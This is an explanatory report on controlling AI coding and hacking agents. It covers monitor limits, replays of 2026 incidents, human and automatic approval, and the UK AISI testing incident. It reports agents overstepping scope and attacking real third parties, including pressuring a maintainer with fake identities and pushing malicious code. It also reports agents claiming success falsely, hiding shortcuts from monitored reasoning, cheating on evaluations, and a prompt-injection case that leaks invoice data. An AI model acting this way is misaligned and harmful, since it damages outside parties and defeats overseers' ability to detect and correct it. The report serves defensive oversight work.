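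A monitor's accuracy is limited by how different leaks look from clean exchanges. Total variation distance (TV) measures this difference from 0 (identical) to 1 (never alike). Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of leaks blocked and the share of clean exchanges approved. For a monitor that sees only one exchange, the highest possible balanced accuracy is ½ + ½ × TV. If the stranger's address is just as plausible as the user's own, TV is 0 and even a perfect reasoner can only guess. A monitor could get every case right if the assistant gives a blood type as the delivery address, because TV is then 1.

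Xu calls the difference between this ceiling and a monitor's actual accuracy the oversight gap. When TV was 1, a 20-line program scored 100%, while nine models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9%, a mean gap of 39.1 points. Individual gaps ranged from 30 to 49 points, and Xu detected no relationship between gap size and capability (rank correlation 0.15, p = 0.71).

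Nine models are too few to settle whether a monitor's capability matters. A rank correlation across nine models has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and a rough 95% interval around Xu's correlation runs from −0.6 to 0.7. Capability could therefore matter a good deal without the study detecting it. Xu also varied only the monitor, so the study doesn't conflict with METR's finding, which concerns what happens as the agent gets stronger.

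A change to the instructions gives better evidence that capability isn't the only factor. When Xu added one sentence asking whether the value was the right kind for the field, mean accuracy among the seven models tested both ways rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to 100%. These models could already tell a blood type from an address, but the original instructions didn't include this check.

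Better instructions don't help when the exchange lacks the necessary information. When the address was plausible, monitors told to imagine what a second run would have produced scored 50.4%, no better than guessing. Six models all scored 100% when given the customer's true stored value and a rule for comparing it, but averaged 68.2% when given the value without the rule.

Telling a monitor what to check may also lead it to ignore everything else. In another test, Xu gave monitors a second run to compare with the first. Monitors that compared only the requested detail caught 99.7% of leaks in that detail but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the reply. Monitors told to look for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean exchanges.

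This suggests that the invoicing company should work on the monitor's instructions and records before paying for a stronger monitor. If the agent sends a customer an invoice, ordinary code can check whether the invoice belongs to that customer.

### Monitors replayed on the 2026 incidents

After their agents broke into other organizations' systems, Anthropic and OpenAI tested whether monitors would have caught them. Anthropic replayed the records of three of its four incidents through several monitors, including the automatic reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode and an offline monitor, which reads records later and is meant mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage.

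| Agent in the incident | Actions the automatic reviewer would have denied | What the offline monitor would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | Flagged the incident, catching about 50% of actions during the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Probably missed it, flagging about 1% of actions |
| Internal research model | 7% | Flagged it, probably only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused |

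Anthropic's new live monitors for blocking sandbox escapes reliably caught the behavior in these incidents. This is encouraging, but Anthropic designed them for this kind of failure, so it is weaker evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar one. The classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5 for cyber misuse would also have stopped all three incidents. They weren't running because Anthropic doesn't use them in cybersecurity tests, where they flag too much legitimate work.

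Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the offline monitor accepted this and treated the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50% of the actions. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in any of the incidents, so an agent's reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the agent isn't trying to mislead it.

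This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that access to reasoning almost always helps. Reasoning probably helps a monitor understand what an agent is doing, but becomes dangerous when the monitor trusts the agent's description of the world. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw only the tool results were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. A company can run its monitor once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate if either run raises an alarm. If each has a 5% false-alarm rate, the combined rate will be at most 10%.

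A monitor that correctly identifies an agent's beliefs may still fail to predict its actions. Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause real harm, but it acted much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

OpenAI reports that, in its own replay, the automatic reviewer in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested, though it calls this result preliminary. It also reports that the reasoning monitors it now uses would have paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had reasoning monitors before the incident, but they focused more on internal coding than on research.

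OpenAI doesn't give a false-alarm rate for either replay, and without one it is hard to know whether staff would have picked out the important page from the others. Fortune (2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an outside investigator of the incident, found that AI analyses of it often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident. Fortune concludes that reasoning monitors may not be a very effective defense. Explaining a tangled incident is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so Greenblatt's finding is probably weak evidence about whether a monitor would raise the alarm. It is more relevant to the half hour after an alarm, when staff may depend on an AI summary to decide whether the alarm is false.

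### Training that removes the evidence

Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding good results. If they also penalize a model for mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning, it may learn to keep taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

Google saw this in a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the course of training, while language associated with shortcuts in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

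If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them in its reasoning, by the end it would have taken 126 and mentioned 80. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would have recorded a 10% drop in shortcuts when they had actually risen by 26%.

In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. That makes the penalty the likely cause, although this is a single small experiment. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presents the experiment as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

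OpenAI also has a policy against grading models' reasoning during training, but it has done so by accident. It investigated and concluded that the accident was unlikely to have substantially affected how well monitors can read the affected models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found the evidence fairly convincing and said it removed about 80% of the reviewer's added concern. A customer can't run this kind of investigation. The invoicing company could receive a model with less informative reasoning and notice only that its monitor was raising fewer alerts.

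### What agents report about themselves

The easiest thing to monitor is the agent's own statement that it has finished or failed. Kumar and colleagues tested how reliable this statement is on 361 desktop tasks. Their main agent, which ran on the model qwen3.7-plus, solved 290 tasks and claimed success on 64 of the 71 it failed. It had a tool for declaring failure but never used it in about 9,100 calls. A much weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved 113 tasks and reported failure 142 times.

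Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability improved the agent's work and removed its willingness to report trouble. Their data support this less strongly than the two totals appear to. The weaker agent claimed success on 214 of the 361 tasks and reached the 100-step limit on the other 147, so most of its admissions probably came when it had run out of steps. The stronger agent ran out of steps in only six of its failures. It also had a separate first stage that correctly refused 20 impossible tasks, and these refusals don't count as admissions. With only two agents in different setups, the comparison can't show that capability caused the difference.

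The stronger agent's success claims were right 81% of the time overall, against 45% for the weaker agent, so a company would have good reason to trust it more. But after more than 50 steps, its claims were right only 41% of the time. As companies give agents longer tasks, they will rely on such claims most for long tasks, where the claims are least reliable.

The agent was often more candid in its reasoning than in its report. In one failed run, it reasoned that it should declare the task infeasible, then reported success. OpenAI found something similar when it asked models follow-up questions about what they had done. The reasoning these questions prompted gave monitors more information than the answers alone.

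### Verdicts on actions, reports and reasoning

The agent's actions are the safest basis for a monitor, because an agent can't do harm without acting. Upgrading the agent's model still weakens a monitor that has to infer the purpose of complicated actions. It doesn't weaken a check against a trusted record, such as the list of which invoices belong to which customer, as long as the agent can't change the record or exploit a bug in the checking code. Monitors that look for unusual behavior need a new threshold for each model, and they miss failures that look like ordinary work. Kumar and colleagues' monitor caught 61% of failures on tasks that involved several applications but none on document tasks, where the agent tended to finish quickly and confidently.

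A company shouldn't count the agent's report as a control, because the report depends on the agent noticing a problem and being willing to admit it. A stronger agent may fail without admitting it. The report is still useful as a list of claims to check.

Chain of thought is currently the best source of information about why an agent is acting, and a monitor that can read it will usually catch more. It is also the least secure of the three over time. The model's developer can accidentally damage it during training, and the customer may see no sign of this. The invoicing company should use it to catch additional problems, but shouldn't remove another control because the reasoning looks harmless.

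## Approval by people, and by automatic reviewers in their place

Where a monitor's alarm could come too late, a company can require approval before an action runs. Approval protects the company only if the reviewer pays attention to the request and understands what the action will do. A developer at the invoicing company might approve, without reading it, a command they would have recognized as dangerous. They might also read a proposed change line by line and still not see that it exposes customer data. Showing fewer prompts may reduce inattention, but it doesn't make a confusing change easier to understand.

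### Attention

In 2026, Anthropic directly tested how closely people attend to permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The command could not run, even if the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The AI classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

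Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue explains only part of the result, because testers missed about 83% even early in a session. Some of them may have read the command without recognizing the danger, but the experiment can't distinguish that from not reading it.

Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so developers would probably be more careful with their own projects. But even if developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch about 41%, less than half the classifier's share.

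In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's single permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. They may well think harder about plans, although a plan also contains more to disagree with.

Attention seems to fade in code review too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by agents. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. However, the study had no measure of the quality of the agents' code. If the code improved, approving more of it with fewer comments was partly reasonable.

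A stronger model can make users pay less attention to approval prompts. It works for longer, so users see more prompts, and it makes fewer mistakes, so they get used to prompts being harmless. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare errors, so a more accurate system can be harder to check.

For single commands, though, approval already provides little protection. Suppose the invoicing company's old model proposed 100 dangerous commands a year and its developers blocked 17% of them, so that 83 ran. If the new model proposes 50 and the developers block 5%, about 48 run. The company is safer after the upgrade, unless each command does much more damage, but only because the model makes fewer mistakes. The developers now block less than a third of the share of dangerous commands they blocked before.

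### Understanding

People can put real effort into a review and still miss defects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw an agent whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible error. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed such a defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though they caught many more defects on some tasks than on others.

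A better display may not fix this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using an agent that operates a web browser. In one task, people used the agent to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 people, the study could have missed a modest gain in accuracy.

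Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had followed a reasonable process. A stronger agent will probably look reasonable more often, including when it is wrong. They didn't test this, because they compared displays rather than agents.

### Harm assembled from permitted steps

A reviewer cannot judge some requests in isolation, however carefully they read them. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The user has allowed it to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. Each step is permitted, but together they send the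 auditor the data that the user wanted to withhold.

To see what would help an approver here, the researchers built a display called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Software outside the agent records every tool call and tracks which data went into each file. When the agent asks for approval, the ledger shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. It also shows the combined effect in one place, which in this case is that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. That statement is linked to the recorded steps, and the approver decides whether the restriction has been broken.

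Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four displays, for 960 decisions in total. Half of the requests were unsafe.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The action's exact details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's restriction and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
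| The same facts, arranged as a ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The log and the ledger contain the same facts, and the difference in their effects is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger didn't help with the hardest version of the problem it was designed for, violations that depended on a link across several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 with either display.

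Understanding a request also takes time. Fifty decisions at the ledger's median speed would take about 28 minutes, twice as long as with the short description. A developer who gets 50 such prompts in a session will probably stop reading them. This study couldn't show when that happens, because each person made only 12 decisions and half of the requests were unsafe. Someone who sees one unsafe request in a thousand would have much less reason to look closely.

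The tracking software worked well when Hossain and colleagues let it block actions without an approver. One agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs, compared with 52 without the software. The number of harmless tasks it completed fell only from 104 to 100 of 120. The tests used small models and scripted tasks, and the software needs a complete record of what the agent did. It is a flaw-dependent control, so it is useful alongside a reviewer-dependent one.

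### Approving the agent's own description

The information in an approval prompt often comes from the agent. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) asked 15 language models to approve or refuse actions. The models refused 30% of the harmful actions when they saw only the agent's description, and 98% when they saw a card that trusted software had built from the actual tool call. In many of the harmful cases, the description left out the harmful part, so even a very capable approver could not have noticed it from the description.

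The card also led the models to refuse 16% of harmless actions, but most of these refusals were due to placeholder text the researchers had used instead of real messages. Without those refusals, the figure would have been about 2%. Kodathala and colleagues tested no people, so the result applies to automatic reviewers and only suggests what might help human ones.

Plans call for caution, even though people reject them more often, because a plan is only the agent's description of what it intends to do. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers tend to treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both shortcuts save time and usually work, but neither would reveal an agent that departs from its plan halfway through.

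Prompts that ask the user to approve a single command show what will run but often not what it will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review contributed to the damage in 105. In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the files. In 80, the user had told the agent to go ahead without asking.

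### How auto mode reviews an action

In auto mode, Claude Code skips the classifier for read-only tools and for edits to files inside the project, which the user can normally undo. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, because those may contain hidden instructions from a third party. As a result, the classifier may not have enough information to identify what a command would affect. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier can't determine whose job it is.

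The check has two stages. The first is quick, answers only yes or no, and leans toward blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons about the same material before deciding. In Anthropic's March tests, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4% but raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. When the check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks the user.

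The 17% comes from 52 real cases in which Claude tried to do more than an employee had agreed to, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed change as permission to overwrite that change's history.

Anthropic later had Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attack auto mode for two weeks. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Part of that test used attacks Anthropic had never seen, which is some evidence that the improvement wasn't limited to known cases.

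Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode. If people working on important live systems preferred to approve actions themselves, serious harm would be more common in manually approved sessions even if both methods worked equally well. The comparison also relies on an AI model's grading of the harm and covers only flagged sessions.

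### Why independent tests found far more misses

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests to maintain software systems, such as cleaning up old files. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the exact targets or the acceptable risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have permitted, partly because its classifier doesn't check edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Even among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went beyond the user's permission and wrongly blocked 31.9% of those that were permitted.

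In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested newer versions of three products with the same requests (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, 2026). The automatic reviewers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. None of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

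The reviewers missed so many out-of-scope actions because 132 of the 143 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, a user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. The agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the reviewer approved. The benchmark counted this as a miss because its answer key allowed only the user's own files to be deleted.

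The researchers then added a sentence to each request saying what the agent was allowed to change. On the 132 actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the reviewers blocked fewer permitted actions. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they left nothing out. Sentences that users write themselves would probably help less.

The tests of Claude Code's reviewer therefore disagree largely because they asked it to recognize different things:

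| Test | What the reviewer had to recognize | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers | A clearly dangerous command | 11% |
| Apollo's attacks, after Anthropic's improvements | A deliberate attack | 7% |
| Real cases at Anthropic | An action beyond what the user had agreed to | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, checked actions only | An ordinary command aimed at something the user hadn't clearly included | 70% |
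| Yang and colleagues, original requests | The same, on a newer version | 54% |
| Yang and colleagues, permitted scope stated | A breach of a written rule | 8% |

Anthropic designed its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise, so it should have blocked many of these actions or asked, even though nobody had written down a rule against them. The high figures don't describe ordinary work, because the benchmark consists of deliberately unclear requests. They are also imprecise, since the 54% is 13 of only 24 actions. When the researchers sent those 24 back to the same reviewer, it missed 10 in one repeat and 16 in another.

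### What the automatic reviewer still depends on

An automatic reviewer removes the attention problem, since it doesn't get tired or rush. It is still a reviewer-dependent control, like the person it replaces, because it has to understand the action. If the company upgrades only the agent, the reviewer can fall behind without anyone intending it. In the version of Claude Code that Yang and colleagues tested, the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and its reviewer on the older Claude Sonnet 5.

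Upgrading the reviewer may not help either, because a more capable model still can't apply a rule it hasn't been given. The researchers sent the same actions to a stronger model from each company. Misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 for Codex and from 25 to 26 of 35 for Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code counts a refusal as a block. Such refusals also raised the number of wrongly blocked actions in another set of tasks from 23 to 134 of 224.

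Once the rules were explicit, giving the reviewer more information reduced misses across the models tested in a common setup. The miss rate fell from 9% to 2% when the reviewer could also read tool results, and to 1% when it also received facts such as each item's owner. Giving the reviewer tool results conflicts with Anthropic's reason for withholding them. A company might avoid this conflict by having ordinary software look up the owner and pass the reviewer only that field.

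A reviewer can also have the right information and approve anyway. In one run with explicit rules, Codex's reviewer approved 16 of 30 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized and of medium risk. In its recorded reasons, it usually noted that the action was small or reversible. This is a sensible way to judge risk, but it means the user's rule wasn't binding.

### What to ask people to approve

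An automatic reviewer can handle routine actions and refer the doubtful ones to a person, but in a test of a similar arrangement, cutting the number of prompts almost in half didn't make people stricter. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the task. When the automatic reviewer referred ten actions, including all seven of these, people approved 46% of the seven, compared with 40% among people who had to decide on all 18 actions.

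Another group set standing rules for reading private data, spending, sending and deleting. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Some of these approvals were reasonable, because going beyond the task isn't always harmful. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But an "ask" rule only postpones the decision until the agent is waiting for an answer.

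The invoicing company should therefore settle as much as it can before the agent starts. If it would always refuse a request, it should remove the agent's access instead of having the agent ask. A developer can then write down the task's scope, for example that the agent may change the code that computes invoice totals but not the tax code or existing tests. The written scope gives an automatic reviewer a rule to apply, and it may also keep the agent from going beyond the task. When Yang and colleagues reran 384 tasks with the scope stated, none of the agents proposed an out-of-scope action. Stating the scope doesn't replace the reviewer, though, because it only restrains the agent if the model follows it.

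While the agent works, the company can stop asking people to approve individual commands inside the sandbox and reserve human approval for actions with effects outside it, such as merging code, sending data to someone outside the company, deleting something without a backup, or giving the agent wider access. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Software outside the agent should write the approval prompts. They should quote the developer's original restriction and show what will change, who will receive the data and where it came from. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also suggests showing whether the action can be undone. It warns that people may click "allow" repeatedly out of habit, so the company shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as permission to stop asking.

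Some changes will be too large for a developer to judge, however well the prompt presents them. The company can ask the agent to split such a change into parts that someone can check separately, but a harmful combination could then be spread across the parts. So someone also has to review the combined result against the original restriction before it reaches customers.

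## Testing controls against the model at its most capable

A company that has limited its agent's access, isolated its programs and decided who approves what still needs evidence that these controls hold against a new model. If the company runs the new model inside them and nothing goes wrong, the controls may be strong, or the model may not have tried to get past them.

### When the model hardly tries

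The chance that a model gets past a control in one run is the chance that it tries, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds when it tries. A test that counts only successes can't separate the two. Suppose the invoicing company runs its new agent on 300 old bug reports in a copy of its sandbox and sees no escapes. If the agent tried to escape every time, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of attempts succeed. If it tried in only six runs, the success rate per attempt could be as high as 39%, and a hidden instruction or a frustrating obstacle that made the agent try more often could then lead to many escapes.

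To measure the control, testers have to get the model to try in every run and give it what it needs to succeed, which is called capability elicitation. The first step is to switch safeguards off. If a model refuses to attack a network filter, the testers learn nothing about the filter. AISI and OpenAI therefore run their hacking tests without the classifiers that normally block misuse. Ordinary customers usually can't turn these classifiers off, but they can at least record refused runs separately instead of counting them as successes for the sandbox.

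The model also needs a large enough computing budget. UK AISI reports in *Updates on AISI's work* that raising the usual caps changes both how capable agents appear and how fast they seem to be improving. A low cap can also hide harmful behavior. In one of the runs in which Claude broke into a real company's systems, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 had spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target before it turned to the real company, so a test that stopped at 1,500 actions would have missed the break-in.

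Testers also need many attempts, because an attack that almost always fails on a single try may work within a hundred. Agents need good tools too, and AISI gave its agents open internet access partly so they could download them. Elicitation therefore removes some controls on purpose, so the test environment has to be safer than the deployment it imitates.

Even a test with generous resources can mismeasure a model's capability. The model might deliberately underperform (sandbagging), and more computing power wouldn't fix that. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

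### Anthropic's order of work for testers

In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

1. Verify the isolation before every evaluation. By default, the sandbox should have no internet access.
2. Have the model under test examine the sandbox. It first reads the configuration, then actually tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise this closely, with no internet connection and ideally inside a second sandbox.
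3. Confirm that each task can be solved in principle.
4. State in the prompt which targets, actions and network connections are in scope, and write the limits as instructions.
5. Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live. The monitor should know the scope, and it should alert a person and end the exercise if the model goes beyond it.

The second step is the closest practical equivalent to the substitution test because it uses a real adversary instead of an imagined one. Telling the model to escape also largely removes the question of whether it would try unprompted. This step has to come after the first because a strong model should not be told to escape a sandbox that might be open to the internet. If the model doesn't escape, that shows only that this model found no way out in that many attempts. Anthropic recommends testing at length because an evaluation may then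 run hundreds or thousands of times.

Written scope is the weakest of the five controls. Anthropic replayed the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing the model had read, it stopped 90% of the time. When the model had taken three turns since the reminder, it stopped 40% of the time. In a replay of an incident involving Opus 4.7, that model stopped completely after a forceful note that access was prohibited. A written scope is therefore well worth including, but how long it works depends on the model.

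These practices apply to testers who run cyber evaluations on models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic doesn't ask customers who use its safeguarded models to follow them. The invoicing company could still adopt most of them, since none requires knowing how the model was trained.

### The incident at the UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI had an incident in July 2026 during tests that lacked several of these steps. It ran seven models through hacking exercises on simulated networks, for a total of 122 runs. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no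 evidence of resulting real-world harm.

| Control | What people relied on it to do | Whether it held |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine sandbox | Keep agents away from AISI's other systems | Yes, but no agent tried to break out |
| The models' training | Keep agents on their task without explicit limits on using the internet or deceiving people | No, in 10 of 122 runs |
| General security monitoring | Notice unusual traffic | Late. It raised an alarm on July 28, three days after the behavior began |
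| The maintainer's review | Keep bad code out of the project | Yes |

The control that failed was the models' alignment training, which AISI had relied on but hardly treated as a control. AISI had deliberately left internet access open, and it hadn't told the agents to stay off real systems because alignment training seemed to make such instructions unnecessary. This had been an acceptable risk with earlier models, but AISI writes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

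Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The other five models never overstepped, but they had only 44 runs in total, about nine each. A model that oversteps a quarter of the time would still have about an 8% chance of completing nine runs without doing so, so the test gives little reassurance about any one of the five.

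Besides tightening internet access, UK AISI now holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, 2026).

### Why the agents stopped when they did

In October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) published AISI's analysis of the incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They inserted up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person, into the summary Mythos 5 had written of its earlier work. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

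With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25. Six of the seven models they compared often kept attacking in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm a real person. A company therefore can't test an agent's restraint by asking what it would do.

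These replays began with an attack already under way, which makes a model more likely to continue it. To see how often models start an attack on their own, the researchers built 100 simulated hacking exercises and gave them to eight models, several times each. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and read the reasoning of models that stopped before trying.

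| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
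| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack wrong or outside its task, while GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles, such as checks that block automated account creation. A more skilled successor could overcome those obstacles, and the figures for OpenAI's next two models are consistent with that. A company that looked only at the scores would mistake GPT-5.5's lack of skill for good behavior.

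The figure for Opus 4.8 is also probably too low, because in 153 of 200 runs the model reasoned at such length that it reached its text limit before the test was due to end. The budget problem arose here even though AISI had designed the test with care.

### Tasks the agent can't finish

Agents are more likely to overstep when nothing they are allowed to do will work. In the hacking tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, agents never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Discussing a task isn't overstepping, and stuck agents have more reason to ask for help, but agents used these discussions to pass each other what they needed to go further. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* now attributes the intrusion to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve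 hard tasks".

Ordinary work can become impossible too, sometimes because of a control. In May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible task. The agent had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on linked files, but it couldn't open them because its sandbox blocked the internet. It kept looking for a solution and eventually tried to break into an internal service to get online. OpenAI was right to block the internet, but it shouldn't have given a persistent agent a job that needed the internet and no acceptable way to fail.

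Some agents try to give up. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable, then tried to end the exercise. Anthropic reports that the command for ending it didn't work because of a mistake in the harness. The model tried to give up seven more times and eventually broke into a third party's systems.

Unsolvable tasks explain only some of the cases in which agents overstep. At AISI, a mistake in some prompts led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed, but in other runs agents overstepped even though they had what they needed to complete the task.

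This complicates the advice to withhold access and wait for the agent to get stuck, because an agent that keeps trying is harmless only if it can't get around the limit. The invoicing company should give its agent a tool for reporting that it can't finish, check that the tool works, and include some bug reports in its tests that the agent can't resolve. For example, it could ask for a fix in code that the agent has no permission to change and see whether the agent reports the problem or looks for a way around the restriction.

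### From stripped-down tests to real deployments

AISI measured its 21% for Mythos 5 on a hacking task, with the internet open and the usual safeguards removed, so the figure isn't a forecast for a company that uses a released model. OpenAI's preliminary experiments suggest that its production set-up could make overstepping more than a hundred times rarer.

Suppose an agent oversteps in 8% of stripped-down runs, about the share at AISI across all models. A hundredfold drop would leave 0.08%, which still gives about a 21% chance of at least one case in 300 runs. The true figure for the invoicing company should be much lower, because bug reports are far less likely to provoke an attack than hacking exercises are. The calculation also assumes that the safeguards help equally with every model and task, which nobody has shown.

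Automatic review can stop a model that ignores its instructions, but the model may try again. Anthropic simulated how its own incidents would have continued if auto mode had blocked an action. Opus 4.7 generally gave up attacking the real target, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. The experiments were too limited to show how often Mythos 5 would eventually have got through.

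A test without safeguards shows what the model could do if they failed, and it is the right one for judging a sandbox or a network filter. A test of the complete set-up shows roughly how often harm gets through in conditions like the tested ones. A company that runs only the second test can't tell which control prevented harm, and may remove that control by mistake.

### Ability and inclination

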